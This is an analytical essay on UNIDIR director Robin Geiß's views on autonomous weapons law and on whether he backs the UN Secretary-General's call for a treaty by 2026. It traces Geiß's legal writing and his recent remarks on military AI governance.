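# Robin Geiß on the UN Secretary-General's call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026

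## The Secretary-General's 2026 deadline and Geiß's role at the UN

Robin Geiß, a German international lawyer, directs the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. He appears never to have said publicly what he thinks of the 2026 deadline that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set for a treaty on autonomous weapons. He came closest in a June 2026 lecture, where he reportedly called a global convention on military artificial intelligence (AI) unrealistic for now, but military AI covers far more than autonomous weapons.

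In July 2023, Guterres asked states to agree by 2026 on a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. Talks in November 2026 ended with no firm commitment, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), so states are going to miss the deadline.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Its sensors gather data about the surroundings, software compares the data with a stored description of a target, and a match triggers the attack. As Human Rights Watch (2024) described it, a person has chosen to use force, but the machine determines where, when and against what. A drone whose pilot watches a video feed and fires each missile by hand is not autonomous, however advanced it is. An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence,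 since a radar and a fixed rule about speed and heading are enough. Laurent Gisel of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told reporters in August 2026 that such weapons already exist. According to UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*, he was particularly worried about weapons run by AI so complex that their operators can no longer anticipate what they will do.

### What Guterres asked for

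The deadline comes from the United Nations' *A New Agenda for Peace* (2023), a policy brief in which Guterres made recommendations to governments ahead of a UN summit in 2024. He recommended that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument", meaning a treaty or a protocol to an existing treaty, but he has no power to make them negotiate. Concluding a treaty means settling its text. Signature, ratification and entry into force usually come later, so a treaty concluded on time might still not have bound any state in 2026.

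The instrument would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that "function without human control or oversight, and which cannot be used" lawfully under international humanitarian law, which requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate civilian harm. It would also "regulate all other types of autonomous weapons systems".

Read literally, the "and" in the first part of the recommendation means that the ban applies only to weapons that fail both tests. A system that hunts tanks in an empty desert with nobody supervising it fails the first test, but a government could argue that it passes the second, in which case the weapon would only be regulated. The paragraph just above the recommendation is broader. In it, Guterres wrote that international law should prohibit any machine that can decide to kill with no human involved, and he attached no condition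 about legality. The "and" was deliberate, since he kept both tests, joined the same way, when he repeated the call in a 2024 report, which Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* quotes.

The New Agenda covers military AI in general separately, on the next page. There Guterres recommended that states develop "norms, rules and principles" through a multilateral process, but he named no treaty or date. So although Geiß doubts that a global convention on military AI is realistic, Guterres did not ask for one in the brief.

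### The two-tier approach

Diplomats call this design, which bans some weapons and restricts the rest, the two-tier approach. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, a paper written for the November 2026 talks, is the fullest short statement of it. In the ICRC's version, the first tier prohibits weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of violating humanitarian law, namely those with unpredictable effects and those that target people directly. The second tier restricts all other autonomous weapons by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration, the situations and the scale of force. The ICRC says the aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons".

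A warship's automatic missile defence is an autonomous weapon by the definition above. Once the crew turns it on and the radar detects a small object approaching at very high speed, the computer opens fire before a human could react. It passes the first tier because its targets are missiles and a crew familiar with the system can predict what it will shoot at and within what distance of the ship. The second tier governs how the navy uses it. The rules might limit it to incoming missiles, allow it to run only when there is a threat of attack, keep it switched off near civilian air routes, and require an officer who can shut it down.

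A small drone that flies over a district and attacks anyone who matches a sensor profile, say a human heat signature together with the outline of a rifle, fails at the first tier because it targets people directly. Its owner cannot make it acceptable by promising short flights over a small area, because such limits matter only at the second tier. This strictness has a practical basis, since a soldier who is surrendering or lying wounded is legally protected from attack but may still match the profile, a danger that Gisel raised at the August briefing. A farmer with a shotgun may also match it. If the same drone looked only for tanks, and did so predictably, it would move to the second tier alongside the ship's defences.

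The New Agenda's wording is less clear about the drone. Its owner might argue that it has oversight and can be used lawfully because an operator watches the flight and the army releases it only over trenches where there are no civilians. Whether that argument works depends on what counts as oversight, which Guterres did not define. People who support "prohibitions and regulations" can want quite different treaties, and SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, recorded in its 2026 yearbook that governments still disagree about where the boundary should run.

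### The joint appeals and the word "ban"

Guterres repeated the demand in October 2023, three months after the New Agenda came out, this time with Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC. In *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, they urged world leaders to open negotiations and finish them by 2026. They were more specific than the brief. They wanted a prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can predict, such as those controlled by machine learning. On that view, even the ship's missile defence could fall into the first tier if its makers replaced the fixed rules with software that learns. They called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that must not be crossed. For all other autonomous weapons, they listed restrictions much like the ICRC's, along with effective human supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate in time.

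On 25 August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric renewed the appeal, writing that the world was now "dangerously close" to crossing that line. They again asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", but this time did not specify what each should cover. They also dropped the end date, demanding instead that negotiations "begin now" and calling the November conference the "clearest path available" for states to take that decision. UN Geneva described the new appeal as renewing a "deadline-driven push". The text only partly supports that description, since it treats 2026 as a year for starting negotiations and gives no year for finishing them. With four months of 2026 left and no treaty negotiations under way, Guterres and Spoljaric seem to have had little alternative.

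The Associated Press report *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (Fortune, 2026) notes that the appeal stops short of a blanket ban, though in speeches Guterres tends to mention only a ban. When he launched the New Agenda in July 2023, he mentioned the prohibition and the 2026 date but not regulation (*Secretary-General's remarks at the launch of the Policy Brief*). In May 2025 he told diplomats in New York that machines able to kill without human control "should be banned by international law", and he repeated the 2026 date (*Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*). At a Geneva conference on AI governance on 6 July 2026, he called the weapons "killer robots" and said they "must", rather than "should", be banned (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses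 Safety, Human Rights*).

Most of this fits the written proposal. Guterres nearly always calls for a ban on machines that take life without human control, which is roughly the proposal's first tier. His speeches leave out the second tier and the legality test, and without that test the ban he describes is somewhat wider than the one he recommended in writing. His May 2025 message went further, ending by looking forward to a world in which lethal autonomous weapons "have no place". Taken literally, that would leave little to regulate. It seems more like rhetoric than a change of policy, since fifteen months later he signed another appeal for prohibitions and restrictions.

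### Geiß and his institute

Geiß (spelled Geiss in UN documents) worked in the law of armed conflict before taking the post. He was a legal adviser to the ICRC in 2004 and 2005 and again from 2007 to 2010, according to the United Nations announcement of his appointment. He then held a chair in international and European law at Potsdam, and from 2014 to 2017 he directed a research project at the Freie Universität Berlin. Just before joining UNIDIR, he ran the Glasgow Centre for International Law and Security and held the Swiss Chair of International Humanitarian Law at the Geneva Academy. He has written a good deal on new military technology, and his official UNIDIR biography, *Robin Geiss*, lists a research handbook on warfare and artificial intelligence among the works he edits.

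Guterres appointed Geiß in February 2021, and Geiß took office that April. His connections to Guterres and the ICRC are easy to overstate. He left the ICRC thirteen years before its president signed the first joint appeal, and Guterres appointed him more than two years before the 2026 deadline existed.

Geiß runs the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which France proposed in 1978 and which started work in 1980. In 1984 the member states gave it a statute by 141 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research*, 1984). The statute, reprinted in a brochure by UNIDIR (1996), makes it "an autonomous institution within the framework of the United Nations" that does independent research on disarmament. Its aims include assisting negotiations under way through "objective and factual studies", but not campaigning for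 a particular treaty.

Under the statute, neither the director nor his staff may seek or take instructions from any government or from any authority outside the UN. The statute has no matching rule to protect their independence from the UN itself. The Secretary-General appoints the director after consulting UNIDIR's board of trustees. His Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters serves as that board, and he appoints its members too, although they serve in a personal capacity. According to UNIDIR, the current members include nationals of the United States, Russia, China and India. The board adopts the work programme and the budget and issues the general directives under which the director works. The statute gives the Secretary-General no say over what the researchers conclude.

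The institute's funding also gives it some independence from UN headquarters. Its main income is voluntary contributions from states and from public and private organisations. The UN's regular budget may help pay for the director and staff, but only up to half of what donors have given or pledged. In the first budget under the new arrangement, set out by the United Nations (1984), the institute expected $293,000 from donors and asked the UN for $146,500, the maximum allowed and a third of the total. The institute therefore depends on donors, many of them governments. To deal with this, the statute lets the director accept earmarked money only for activities that the board has approved. Any other gift with conditions needs the board's consent.

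The article on the UNIDIR director's duties gives no sign that he speaks for the Secretary-General. He drafts the programme and the budget, hires staff, negotiates arrangements with governments and agencies, accepts contributions, and reports to the board and to the General Assembly. Even the annual report goes through the trustees, who endorsed the *Report of the Director of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research* (2026) in New York on 24 June 2026. Journalists in Geneva heard Guterres's position on autonomous weapons that August from Mélanie Régimbal of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, a department of his Secretariat.

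Guterres's call for a ban and his 2026 deadline therefore cannot be attributed to Geiß. But Geiß is also less free to speak than a professor, because he is a UN official and the statute requires him to refrain from anything that might reflect on his position as one. It would be surprising if he openly attacked a flagship proposal of the man who appointed him, so the fact that he has not is poor evidence that he agrees with it.

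Geiß explicitly endorsed Guterres's views in a 2021 interview for Genève Internationale's *The Interview*. Asked what global governance should look like in a few decades, he quoted the Secretary-General on solidarity between nations and on bringing in civil society, business and young people, and said this "really encapsulates my own thinking". The interview took place almost two years before Guterres set the 2026 deadline and did not cover autonomous weapons.

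## Geiß's legal writing before he joined UNIDIR

Geiß recommended a binding ban on some autonomous weapons eight years before Guterres set the 2026 deadline, in *The International-Law Dimension of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2015), a study for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Social Democratic Party. Six months after the study, at UN talks in Geneva, he said that people who wanted to ban autonomous weapons because of their risks went too far. The two positions are consistent if, as seems likely, he wanted to ban only a small group of these weapons.

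### The ban he proposed in 2015

Geiß began with what he called critical decisions, those that put a person's life, bodily integrity or other weighty legal interests at stake. He argued that international law and ethics both forbid handing such decisions to a completely autonomous system, and that a human must always have the final say over life and death. He therefore argued that Germany should press for the highest possible degree of human control over critical decisions, and for binding international rules against completely autonomous lethal weapons. He wanted it to do this within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, and outside it if necessary.

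This looks like an early version of the two-tier approach, though the banned group is narrow. Geiß wrote that no completely autonomous weapons existed yet, although warships already carried missile defences that could fire by themselves. He must have meant something narrower than the usual definition, probably a weapon that leaves no person with the final decision. His ban would cover the drone that attacks anyone who looks like a rifleman, but not the ship's missile defence, because the missiles it targets have no right to life. He was aware that this was speculative. In *Present futures*, Bhuta, Beck and Geiß (2016) described the subject as a technology that nobody had yet built and whose definition was still disputed.

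Even if the law already forbids delegating these decisions, a treaty would settle the matter for the states that joined. Geiß offered his principle as a "basic assumption" for future regulation, which suggests that he did not expect every government to accept it as existing law. A treaty would also apply however well the machines performed. Campaigners often call these weapons unlawful because they cannot tell civilians from combatants, but as Rosert and Sauer (2019) explain in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, by that argument a machine that learned to do so would become acceptable. They would base a ban on human dignity instead. Geiß's argument would also still apply to a machine with perfect aim, because the machine would be deciding whom to kill.

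The harder objection is that the law of war lets soldiers kill enemy fighters, often without seeing them. An artillery crew shelling a trench knows nothing about the individuals in it, so it is unclear why a machine's choice should be worse. *Preventive Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the Berlin think tank the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), gives the usual answer. It argues that a machine treats its target as a data point because it cannot reflect on what it is doing, and that better technology will not change this. This explains why accuracy is not enough, but it does less to distinguish the machine from the artillery crew. A government that finds the dignity argument unconvincing has little legal reason to accept Geiß's ban.

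### What he told the CCW in 2016

The chair of the CCW experts' meeting in April 2016 asked Geiß to analyse risk management and accountability. In his statement, *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2016), he said states must not field any autonomous weapon that cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict. Existing law already prohibits such weapons. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review whether new weapons can comply, and Geiß called it a logical starting point.

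A weapon can pass its review and still go wrong in combat. Geiß thought this risk was higher than usual for autonomous weapons, because even thorough testing might not show how they would behave on a real battlefield. He rejected both calls to ban them for that reason and the view that any risk left over after the review was generally acceptable. He argued that deploying these weapons was not unlawful in itself, but that it was a high-risk activity in some settings, and that a state that enjoyed the military benefits should be responsible for the accidents.

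Geiß still supported human control. On 18 April, three days after the Geneva meeting ended, he told an audience at NATO headquarters that targeting decisions affecting life and physical integrity should not be left to fully autonomous systems. He reported the remark in the University of Glasgow School of Law's *UN Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in Geneva* (2016). The ban he had proposed in 2015 would have covered even a perfectly reliable machine, unlike the ban he rejected in Geneva, which was a response to accidents.

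Some tension remains, because in Geneva he discussed sending a robot into a busy city as a case that calls for very strict precautions, without adding that a human must make the decisions about killing. He may have left this out because his brief was risk and accountability. Still, a diplomat who heard only the Geneva statement could reasonably have thought he supported regulation alone.

The campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the treaty provision, circulated a briefing at the same meeting. It reported that civil society organisations and a small number of states doubted whether improving national weapons reviews was the best approach. One problem is that each government judges its own weapons, usually in private. Ten years later, *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) found that no state had publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon. Geiß partly met this criticism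 by treating the review as only a first step, but the further duties he proposed would also depend heavily on governments policing themselves.

### Who answers when a machine errs

A state is responsible under international law for an act that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Geiß thought attribution was easy. Soldiers are organs of the state, so if a soldier decides to send a robot on a mission, everything the robot does counts as an act of the state. He saw no need for lawyers to invent "e-persons" or hold a robot accountable. He acknowledged that an individual's criminal responsibility would be harder to establish.

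Bérénice Boutin of the Asser Institute in The Hague thinks attribution is less simple. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2022), she points out that a state can act only through human beings, so there must be human conduct to attribute. If an operator formally supervises a system but has no real ability to influence it, one can argue that the operator did nothing that caused the breach. Boutin accepts, however, that the harm can always be traced to human choices. Geiß relied on one of those choices, the decision to deploy, and limited his claim to cases where humans still make it. He did not explain why a decision to launch should be close enough, for attribution, to an attack that nobody foresaw and that happens perhaps hours later.

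Magdalena Pacholska, also of the Asser Institute, largely agrees with Geiß about existing weapons. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022), she argues that the state remains responsible through the commander who authorises the weapon's use. For future machines that can rewrite their own rules, she suggests treating the machine as an agent of the state, much like a soldier. That would partly meet Boutin's objection, and the state would still be responsible. Neither solution helps much with rebel groups. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) noted that attribution becomes more complex when a non-state armed group uses AI weapons. Geiß's argument assumes a regular army.

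He saw more difficulty in proving a breach. A state violates some rules simply by causing the forbidden result, but it violates others only if it was at fault, meaning it acted with intent, recklessness or negligence. Geiß considered it unsettled which rules require fault. He asked the diplomats to imagine a commander who fields a thoroughly tested and properly authorised weapon, which then unexpectedly causes a result the law forbids. The commander was neither malicious nor careless, and a robot has no state of mind, so the state may escape responsibility if the rule requires fault. The system may also be so complex that investigators cannot prove what went wrong.

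Pacholska's work suggests that this gap could affect one of the most basic rules of war, the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. She imagines villagers fleeing an attack at night, carrying machetes to protect themselves. When they approach a military base and do not heed its warnings, its automatic defence system fires on them. Some scholars would call this a violation whatever anyone intended. Others say that directing an attack at civilians implies intent, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not a violation. Pacholska finds modest support for the second view in case law, including a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission. If that view is right, and the base had taken every feasible precaution, the state might not have broken the rule.

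She concludes that the fault lies in humanitarian law rather than in AI, since human sentries could make the same mistake about the villagers. That weakens the case for a special regime for autonomous weapons but does not defeat it, because Geiß expected such weapons to cause more accidents than usual and those accidents to be harder to explain.

One of his remedies was strict liability, which would make the state liable without proof of fault. A milder version would presume fault and leave the state to disprove it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Space Liability Convention of 1972 offered a precedent. Volvo had also recently promised to accept full liability for accidents caused by its self-driving technology. Geiß himself raised the main objection, that weapons are supposed to cause damage. All the damage is unwanted when a satellite falls on a farm, but an attack on an arms depot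 may lawfully harm some civilians nearby, so a liability treaty would have to specify which harm the attacker must pay for. Geiß said only that this needed further thought.

*Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), a book chapter Geiß wrote with the lawyer Henning Lahmann, addresses the broader question of whether humanitarian law, which was written with human beings in mind, is suitable for machines at all. The University of Glasgow, his former employer, says in *Shaping the global regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an account of his influence, that this research found the law unclear on weapons testing, on how humans and machines should interact, and on what meaningful human control requires. Those findings support clearer rules, which could include a ban but need not. In 2021 Geiß and Lahmann published an article on the wider subject of military AI, which the introduction to the *Research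 Handbook on Warfare and Artificial Intelligence* draws on.

### Duties of care before deployment

Geiß's other remedy was to prevent the accident. Article 1 of each of the four Geneva Conventions requires states to ensure respect for the law in all circumstances. He derived from it a duty of care, which lawyers call due diligence, that applies before anyone deploys the weapon. A state that neglected its precautions would be responsible for the neglect, so a court would not need to establish whether anyone had intended the unlawful attack.

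The precautions would increase with the danger. A robot in a crowded city would need far more of them than one in a closed-off area with no people. Geiß suggested automatic shut-off devices, live monitoring, and cautious programming that makes a machine double-check or fire only after someone has fired at it. The ship's missile defence on the open sea would probably need few precautions, and the drone hunting riflemen over a town would need many. But even the drone would be allowed if it could obey the law and enough precautions were taken. Only the principle from his 2015 study would prohibit it.

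He also warned that due diligence duties would remain "empty shells" until states clarified what they required. Due diligence means doing what a reasonable actor would do, and nobody knows what is reasonable with a technology that has no track record or agreed standards. Glasgow quotes a letter in which the chief legal officer of the ICRC later credited him with helping to move the debate towards such duties. In 2019 the CCW states adopted guiding principles under which risk assessment and mitigation should be part of a weapon's design, testing and deployment, but that wording sets no standard of care.

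In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues cite Geiß's statement as an example of the risk-management approach. Writing about eight years after him, they found that no framework existed for assessing the risks. They propose one adapted from climate policy, which combines the likelihood and severity of harm with how much risk a community will accept. They admit it is hard to say who that community would be internationally. This is also a serious problem for Geiß's proposal, since the army that launches a weapon and the civilians living where it is used are unlikely to accept the same risk.

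### His advice and German policy

Glasgow describes Geiß's research as "instrumental in shaping" Germany's policy on autonomous weapons. It says Germany favours a step-by-step approach, based on the argument that an effective ban has to bring in the countries now developing fully autonomous weapons. Geiß recommended something different in 2015, when he told the government to seek a binding ban and to go beyond the CCW if necessary. Because the CCW decides by consensus, leaving it would have meant going ahead without the states that objected, quite possibly including the ones Germany hoped to win over.

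Germany did pursue a similar goal. In the German Federal Foreign Office's *Foreign Minister Maas on agreement of guiding principles* (2019), Heiko Maas said that Germany wanted a worldwide ban on fully autonomous lethal weapons. Geiß had asked the government to seek a treaty, but it supported measures that create no legal obligations. It put forward a draft political declaration with France in 2018, and Maas welcomed the 2019 guiding principles, which his ministry called "politically binding". The government may have seen these measures as steps towards a treaty.

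By 2022 Germany still had no national position on autonomous weapons, according to SWP (2022), which advised the government to prepare for talks in other forums. Geiß had raised the possibility of such talks seven years earlier. The only firm indication of Germany's position that SWP found was a promise in the governing parties' coalition agreement to work towards outlawing weapons "completely beyond the control of humans". This is a weaker test than Geiß's. A drone that an operator can call off is not completely beyond human control, even if the operator plays no part in choosing its victims and so has not made the decision to kill.

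Most of the evidence for his personal influence comes from letters that Glasgow collected for the Research Excellence Framework. This British assessment helps determine university funding, so the university had good reason to present his influence generously. A former deputy head of arms control at the German Foreign Office wrote that Geiß had "contributed to informing government policy" on aspects of a regulatory framework. This statement is credible and more modest than Glasgow's own claim. The ministry clearly valued him, since it commissioned him to edit a collection of statements from the 2016 talks, which went to all 124 CCW member states, and invited him to address a G7 meeting in support of the ministry's strategy.

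In November 2017 Germany and France told the CCW that humans should continue to make the ultimate decisions about lethal force, which is close to Geiß's 2015 wording. Others also gave Germany this advice. He belonged to a task force of the Heinrich Böll Foundation, linked to the German Greens, whose 2018 report by Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, urged German decision-makers to oppose autonomous weapons and expressed hope for a UN ban. His advice and German policy shared a goal, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to him.

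His influence is better documented in Norway. In 2019 he advised a government committee on how to define the autonomous weapons that should be prohibited. The committee was reviewing the ethical guidelines of the state pension fund, which held about $1 trillion. The fund then barred investment in certain lethal autonomous weapons. A member of its Council on Ethics wrote that Geiß's research and briefing had "heavily informed" the definition. The council planned to monitor companies that might be developing such weapons, and the fund would exclude any that refused to comply.

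## What Geiß has said as UNIDIR director

Geiß is not known to have commented publicly on the 2026 deadline. Since July 2023 he has spoken mostly about military AI as a whole, and often about the risk that it could destabilise relations between nuclear-armed states.

### New York, Paris and A Coruña

Geiß did not mention autonomous weapons, a treaty or 2026 when he briefed the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, on 26 October 2023, three months after the New Agenda for Peace came out (verbatim record, UN General Assembly, 2023). He spent most of his ten minutes on UNIDIR's donors, staff and research programmes. He mentioned the CCW once, as one of the forums the institute works with, and listed "responsible AI in the military domain" among the priorities for 2024, along with biological risks and improvised weapons.

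That silence means little, because the meeting was about the UN's disarmament bodies and the speakers who brought up the New Agenda did so in general terms. Geiß was also addressing his funders. He told the committee that voluntary contributions made up more than 90 per cent of UNIDIR's income, that the UN's regular budget paid for only 2 of its 66 positions, and that its donors included all five permanent members of the Security Council. Two of those five, the United States and Russia, oppose new binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Arguing for or against the treaty would have annoyed some of the governments that fund UNIDIR.

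Geiß spoke on a panel about hostile uses of AI at the Paris Peace Forum in October 2025. UNIDIR's *What risks will artificial general intelligence and the race for tech domination* (2025) quotes his warning that a failure to adapt to new threats, including the large-scale use of AI in weapons and military decision-making, "could undermine strategic stability". Strategic stability means that nuclear-armed rivals see no advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. AI could weaken it by, for example, wrongly reporting a missile launch or leaving leaders only minutes to respond.

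Guterres has a somewhat different concern. In a video message to the November 2026 conference, reported in Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026), he urged states to prevent the use and spread of "these merciless weapons" and never to stop protecting civilians. A two-tier treaty would address this concern, but it would do much less about the danger Geiß described in Paris, because it would not cover software that advises a general without carrying out attacks itself.

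On 4 and 5 February 2026 Geiß attended the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain. These summits take place outside the UN. According to UNIDIR's (2026) paraphrase of his plenary speech, he said that REAIM had reached an inflection point and that future work on military AI needed to be coherent now that UN processes were growing. UNIDIR also quoted him as saying that military AI, if properly governed, "could help reduce harm to civilians". It could give armed forces a clearer picture of their surroundings, show them what remains uncertain and help them use force with more care.

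Those benefits come mainly from software that informs a human decision, such as a program that warns an officer that the building on the screen could be a school. Someone can welcome such software and still want to ban drones that attack anyone who looks like a rifleman, so the quotation does not show that Geiß disagrees with Guterres.

The summit went badly for anyone who hoped for common rules. Only 35 of the 80 states represented were willing to sign its closing list of recommendations, Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence*. The United States and China did not sign.

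### A remark about a "single, unified framework"

On 17 June 2026 UNIDIR launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security and published an interview with Geiß, *A new home for AI governance*. He wanted better coordination, more capacity and better-informed dialogue, and said that "the goal is not a single, unified framework".

Geiß made this remark in response to a question about the fragmented state of AI governance in general, and his answer covered human rights, development and digital governance as well as arms control. He was arguing for better connections between the parts of this patchwork, which would include a treaty on autonomous weapons, and was not rejecting the treaty. The remark does suggest that he would not put much effort into a single agreement covering all of AI governance.

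The interviewer also asked Geiß which developments concerned him most. He said the concern was "less about any single application" than about the cumulative impact of AI on military systems, cyber operations, critical infrastructure and the information environment. The treaty Guterres wants would deal with roughly one application, so Geiß might well support it but is unlikely to think it would be enough.

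### The Beijing lecture

On 30 June 2026 Geiß lectured to nearly 100 people at Tsinghua University in Beijing. *‘Machine warfare is coming’*, Yang's report for the South China Morning Post, gives the fullest account of the lecture and takes its title from a direct quotation from Geiß. He warned that autonomous weapons and a much faster pace of battle were transforming how armies operate. He called the security environment "dangerous", citing proliferation, international tension and too little discussion of nuclear weapons among the superpowers, and said AI was also "destabilising the entire system".

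Geiß's remark about a treaty is available only in Yang's paraphrase. She wrote that he conceded it was "unrealistic in the current geopolitical climate" to expect a worldwide convention on military AI. She also paraphrased him as saying that countries broadly agreed on three principles: international humanitarian law must apply to AI weapons, humans must keep control over the use of force, and AI must stay out of nuclear command and control.

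According to Yang's paraphrase, Geiß then suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. "If I could make a wish", he said, the United States and China would address the issue between them.

Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which helped organise the lecture, published its own summary three weeks later. In CISS's *Dr. Robin Geiss Delivers Lecture at Tsinghua Global Vision Lecture* (2026), Geiß urges countries to uphold multilateralism, improve global rules, and apply international law and human control throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The stated goal is a "global AI governance framework". The summary leaves out the moratorium and his doubts about a convention.

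The two accounts are compatible. Geiß could want better global rules and still think a convention was out of reach for now, and both versions include international law and human control. They probably differ because Yang was writing for a newspaper's section on US-China relations, where deadlock would be newsworthy, while CISS was summarising a lecture subtitled "A Multilateral Vision" for the university that had hosted it. Geiß may also have made the remark in the discussion after the lecture, which covered AI governance and great-power competition. However, the only evidence that he made it is one newspaper report. His institute's account of the trip, UNIDIR (2026), mentions the lecture but not the remark.

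On 1 July he briefed Chinese experts on the UN's recent consultations on military AI and recommended priorities for future dialogue, according to CISS (2026), which does not list those priorities. The same week, he also joined a Red Cross panel on unmanned systems in armed conflict. That topic is closer to Guterres's proposed treaty, but UNIDIR's account does not include his remarks.

### Why the remark is not a verdict on the treaty

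A convention on military AI would have to cover intelligence analysis, battle planning, logistics and many other uses, whereas Guterres asked for a treaty only on autonomous weapons.

States also discuss the two subjects separately. They have discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW since 2014, but the first UN gathering on military AI as a whole took place in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026 (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). SIPRI (2025) suggested that states might be missing an opportunity to align the two discussions. When Geiß spoke in Beijing, the talks on military AI had barely begun, while the talks on autonomous weapons already had a draft, which the ICRC (2026) called a "robust framework" for a binding instrument. He could consistently have thought that a convention on military AI was unrealistic and that a treaty on autonomous weapons was achievable.

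The paraphrase is also a problem because Yang's report opens with a milder version, that a convention remains "unlikely in the short term". Diplomats often work for years on treaties that are unlikely to be agreed soon, but they have less reason to pursue an unrealistic one. It is unclear which version is closer to what Geiß said. Yang also chose the word "conceded", which suggests that Geiß would have liked a convention.

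The remark may still indicate how he sees Guterres's deadline. He reportedly named the geopolitical climate as the obstacle, and that climate also affects the talks on autonomous weapons. Many of the same governments take part, and in the CCW any one of them can block a decision. If Geiß thinks a convention on military AI is hopeless for this reason, he probably doesn't expect all the major powers to agree on autonomous weapons within six months.

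That is only an inference about his view of the treaty's prospects. It does not show whether he thinks such a treaty is a good idea, or whether he would favour one among willing states only, an option he had left open in 2015.

Unlike Geiß, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the Geneva talks, has publicly judged the deadline. According to ThePrint, he said in March 2026 that it would realistically be missed, even though it lay outside the remit of his talks. Geiß may have felt less free to say so as a UN official, or may have thought the point too obvious to make.

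### How the three principles relate to bans and restrictions

Yang described the three principles as ones that countries broadly agree on, so they are better evidence of what Geiß thinks governments will accept than of what he would put in a treaty himself.

Geiß's reference to the principle that humanitarian law applies to AI weapons does not show that he supports new rules. The principle fits both tiers of Guterres's proposal, since each is partly meant to keep weapons within that law. But the United States and Russia accept the principle and reject the treaty, and a government can even use the principle to argue that existing law is enough.

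Human control is more closely connected to the ban. If humans must always keep control over the use of force, no army may field a weapon that works without human control, even if it attacks only lawful targets. Taken literally, this requirement is stricter than Guterres's written recommendation, since it would rule out even the unsupervised tank hunter in the empty desert. Human control is also why the restrictions require an officer who can shut down the ship's missile defence.

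Governments can agree on the phrase without agreeing on what it requires. The draft under discussion in Geneva in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", which can be interpreted in many ways. In A Coruña, Jeroen van der Vlugt, the chief information officer of the Dutch defence ministry, said the rule that a human must always trigger the weapon was outdated and no longer true even of conventional systems. The drone that hunts riflemen is unacceptable by the standard Geiß set in 2015, but a government that thinks an operator watching the flight is enough could keep it and still say it accepts human control.

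Keeping AI out of nuclear command and control is mostly a separate issue from Guterres's treaty, because a warning system that advises a president to launch missiles does not itself select and attack targets. The principle is still a flat prohibition, and it fits Geiß's worry about strategic stability. He apparently thinks governments broadly accept at least one clear limit on military AI, though he considers a general convention unrealistic.

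### The moratorium

Under the moratorium Geiß suggested, scientists would identify technical thresholds that are dangerous to cross, and the United States and China would presumably agree not to cross them for the time being. Yang's report contains no example of a threshold and does not specify how long the moratorium would last or whether it would be legally binding.

The idea is closer to the ban than to the restrictions, because it would stop certain systems from appearing rather than govern how armies use them. But it would judge systems by what the technology can do, while the ICRC's test is based on whom a weapon targets or how predictable its effects are.

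If the scientists drew the line at weapons whose software keeps learning during combat, the moratorium would overlap with the ban on unpredictable weapons that Guterres and Spoljaric called for in 2023. It would not stop the drone that hunts riflemen if the drone compared heat signatures and outlines with a fixed profile, because that requires no new technology. Yet this drone is among the clearest candidates for a ban. A moratorium would be a poor substitute for the treaty because it could slow the most advanced systems while leaving crude machines that kill people unregulated.

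This agreement would have practical advantages. It would need only two parties, whereas the CCW has 128, and a government may find it easier to accept a halt that it can later end. If scientists set the thresholds, diplomats might also avoid some of their usual disputes over definitions. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel in the Chinese army who spoke at the lecture, also thought that China and the United States should lead in making rules rather than wait for Europe.

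The annual report that Geiß submitted to the General Assembly in July 2026 similarly calls for ideas that find "workable ways forward when traditional channels are blocked". It also describes UNIDIR's plan to draw lessons from the origins of Cold War agreements and explore what states could do unilaterally to revive arms control.

Verification would be a serious problem. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot tell from the outside whether a drone's software has crossed a threshold, and an update could change that overnight. The audience in Beijing discussed verification with Geiß, though neither account includes his answer. The two governments also seem unlikely to agree, since both had just declined to sign the recommendations in A Coruña. Even if they did agree, other countries could carry on. Ermert mentions Israel's Harpy, an autonomous munition, among the systems armed forces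 already use. Geiß's use of the word "wish" suggests he knew the chances were slim.

### What UNIDIR has published

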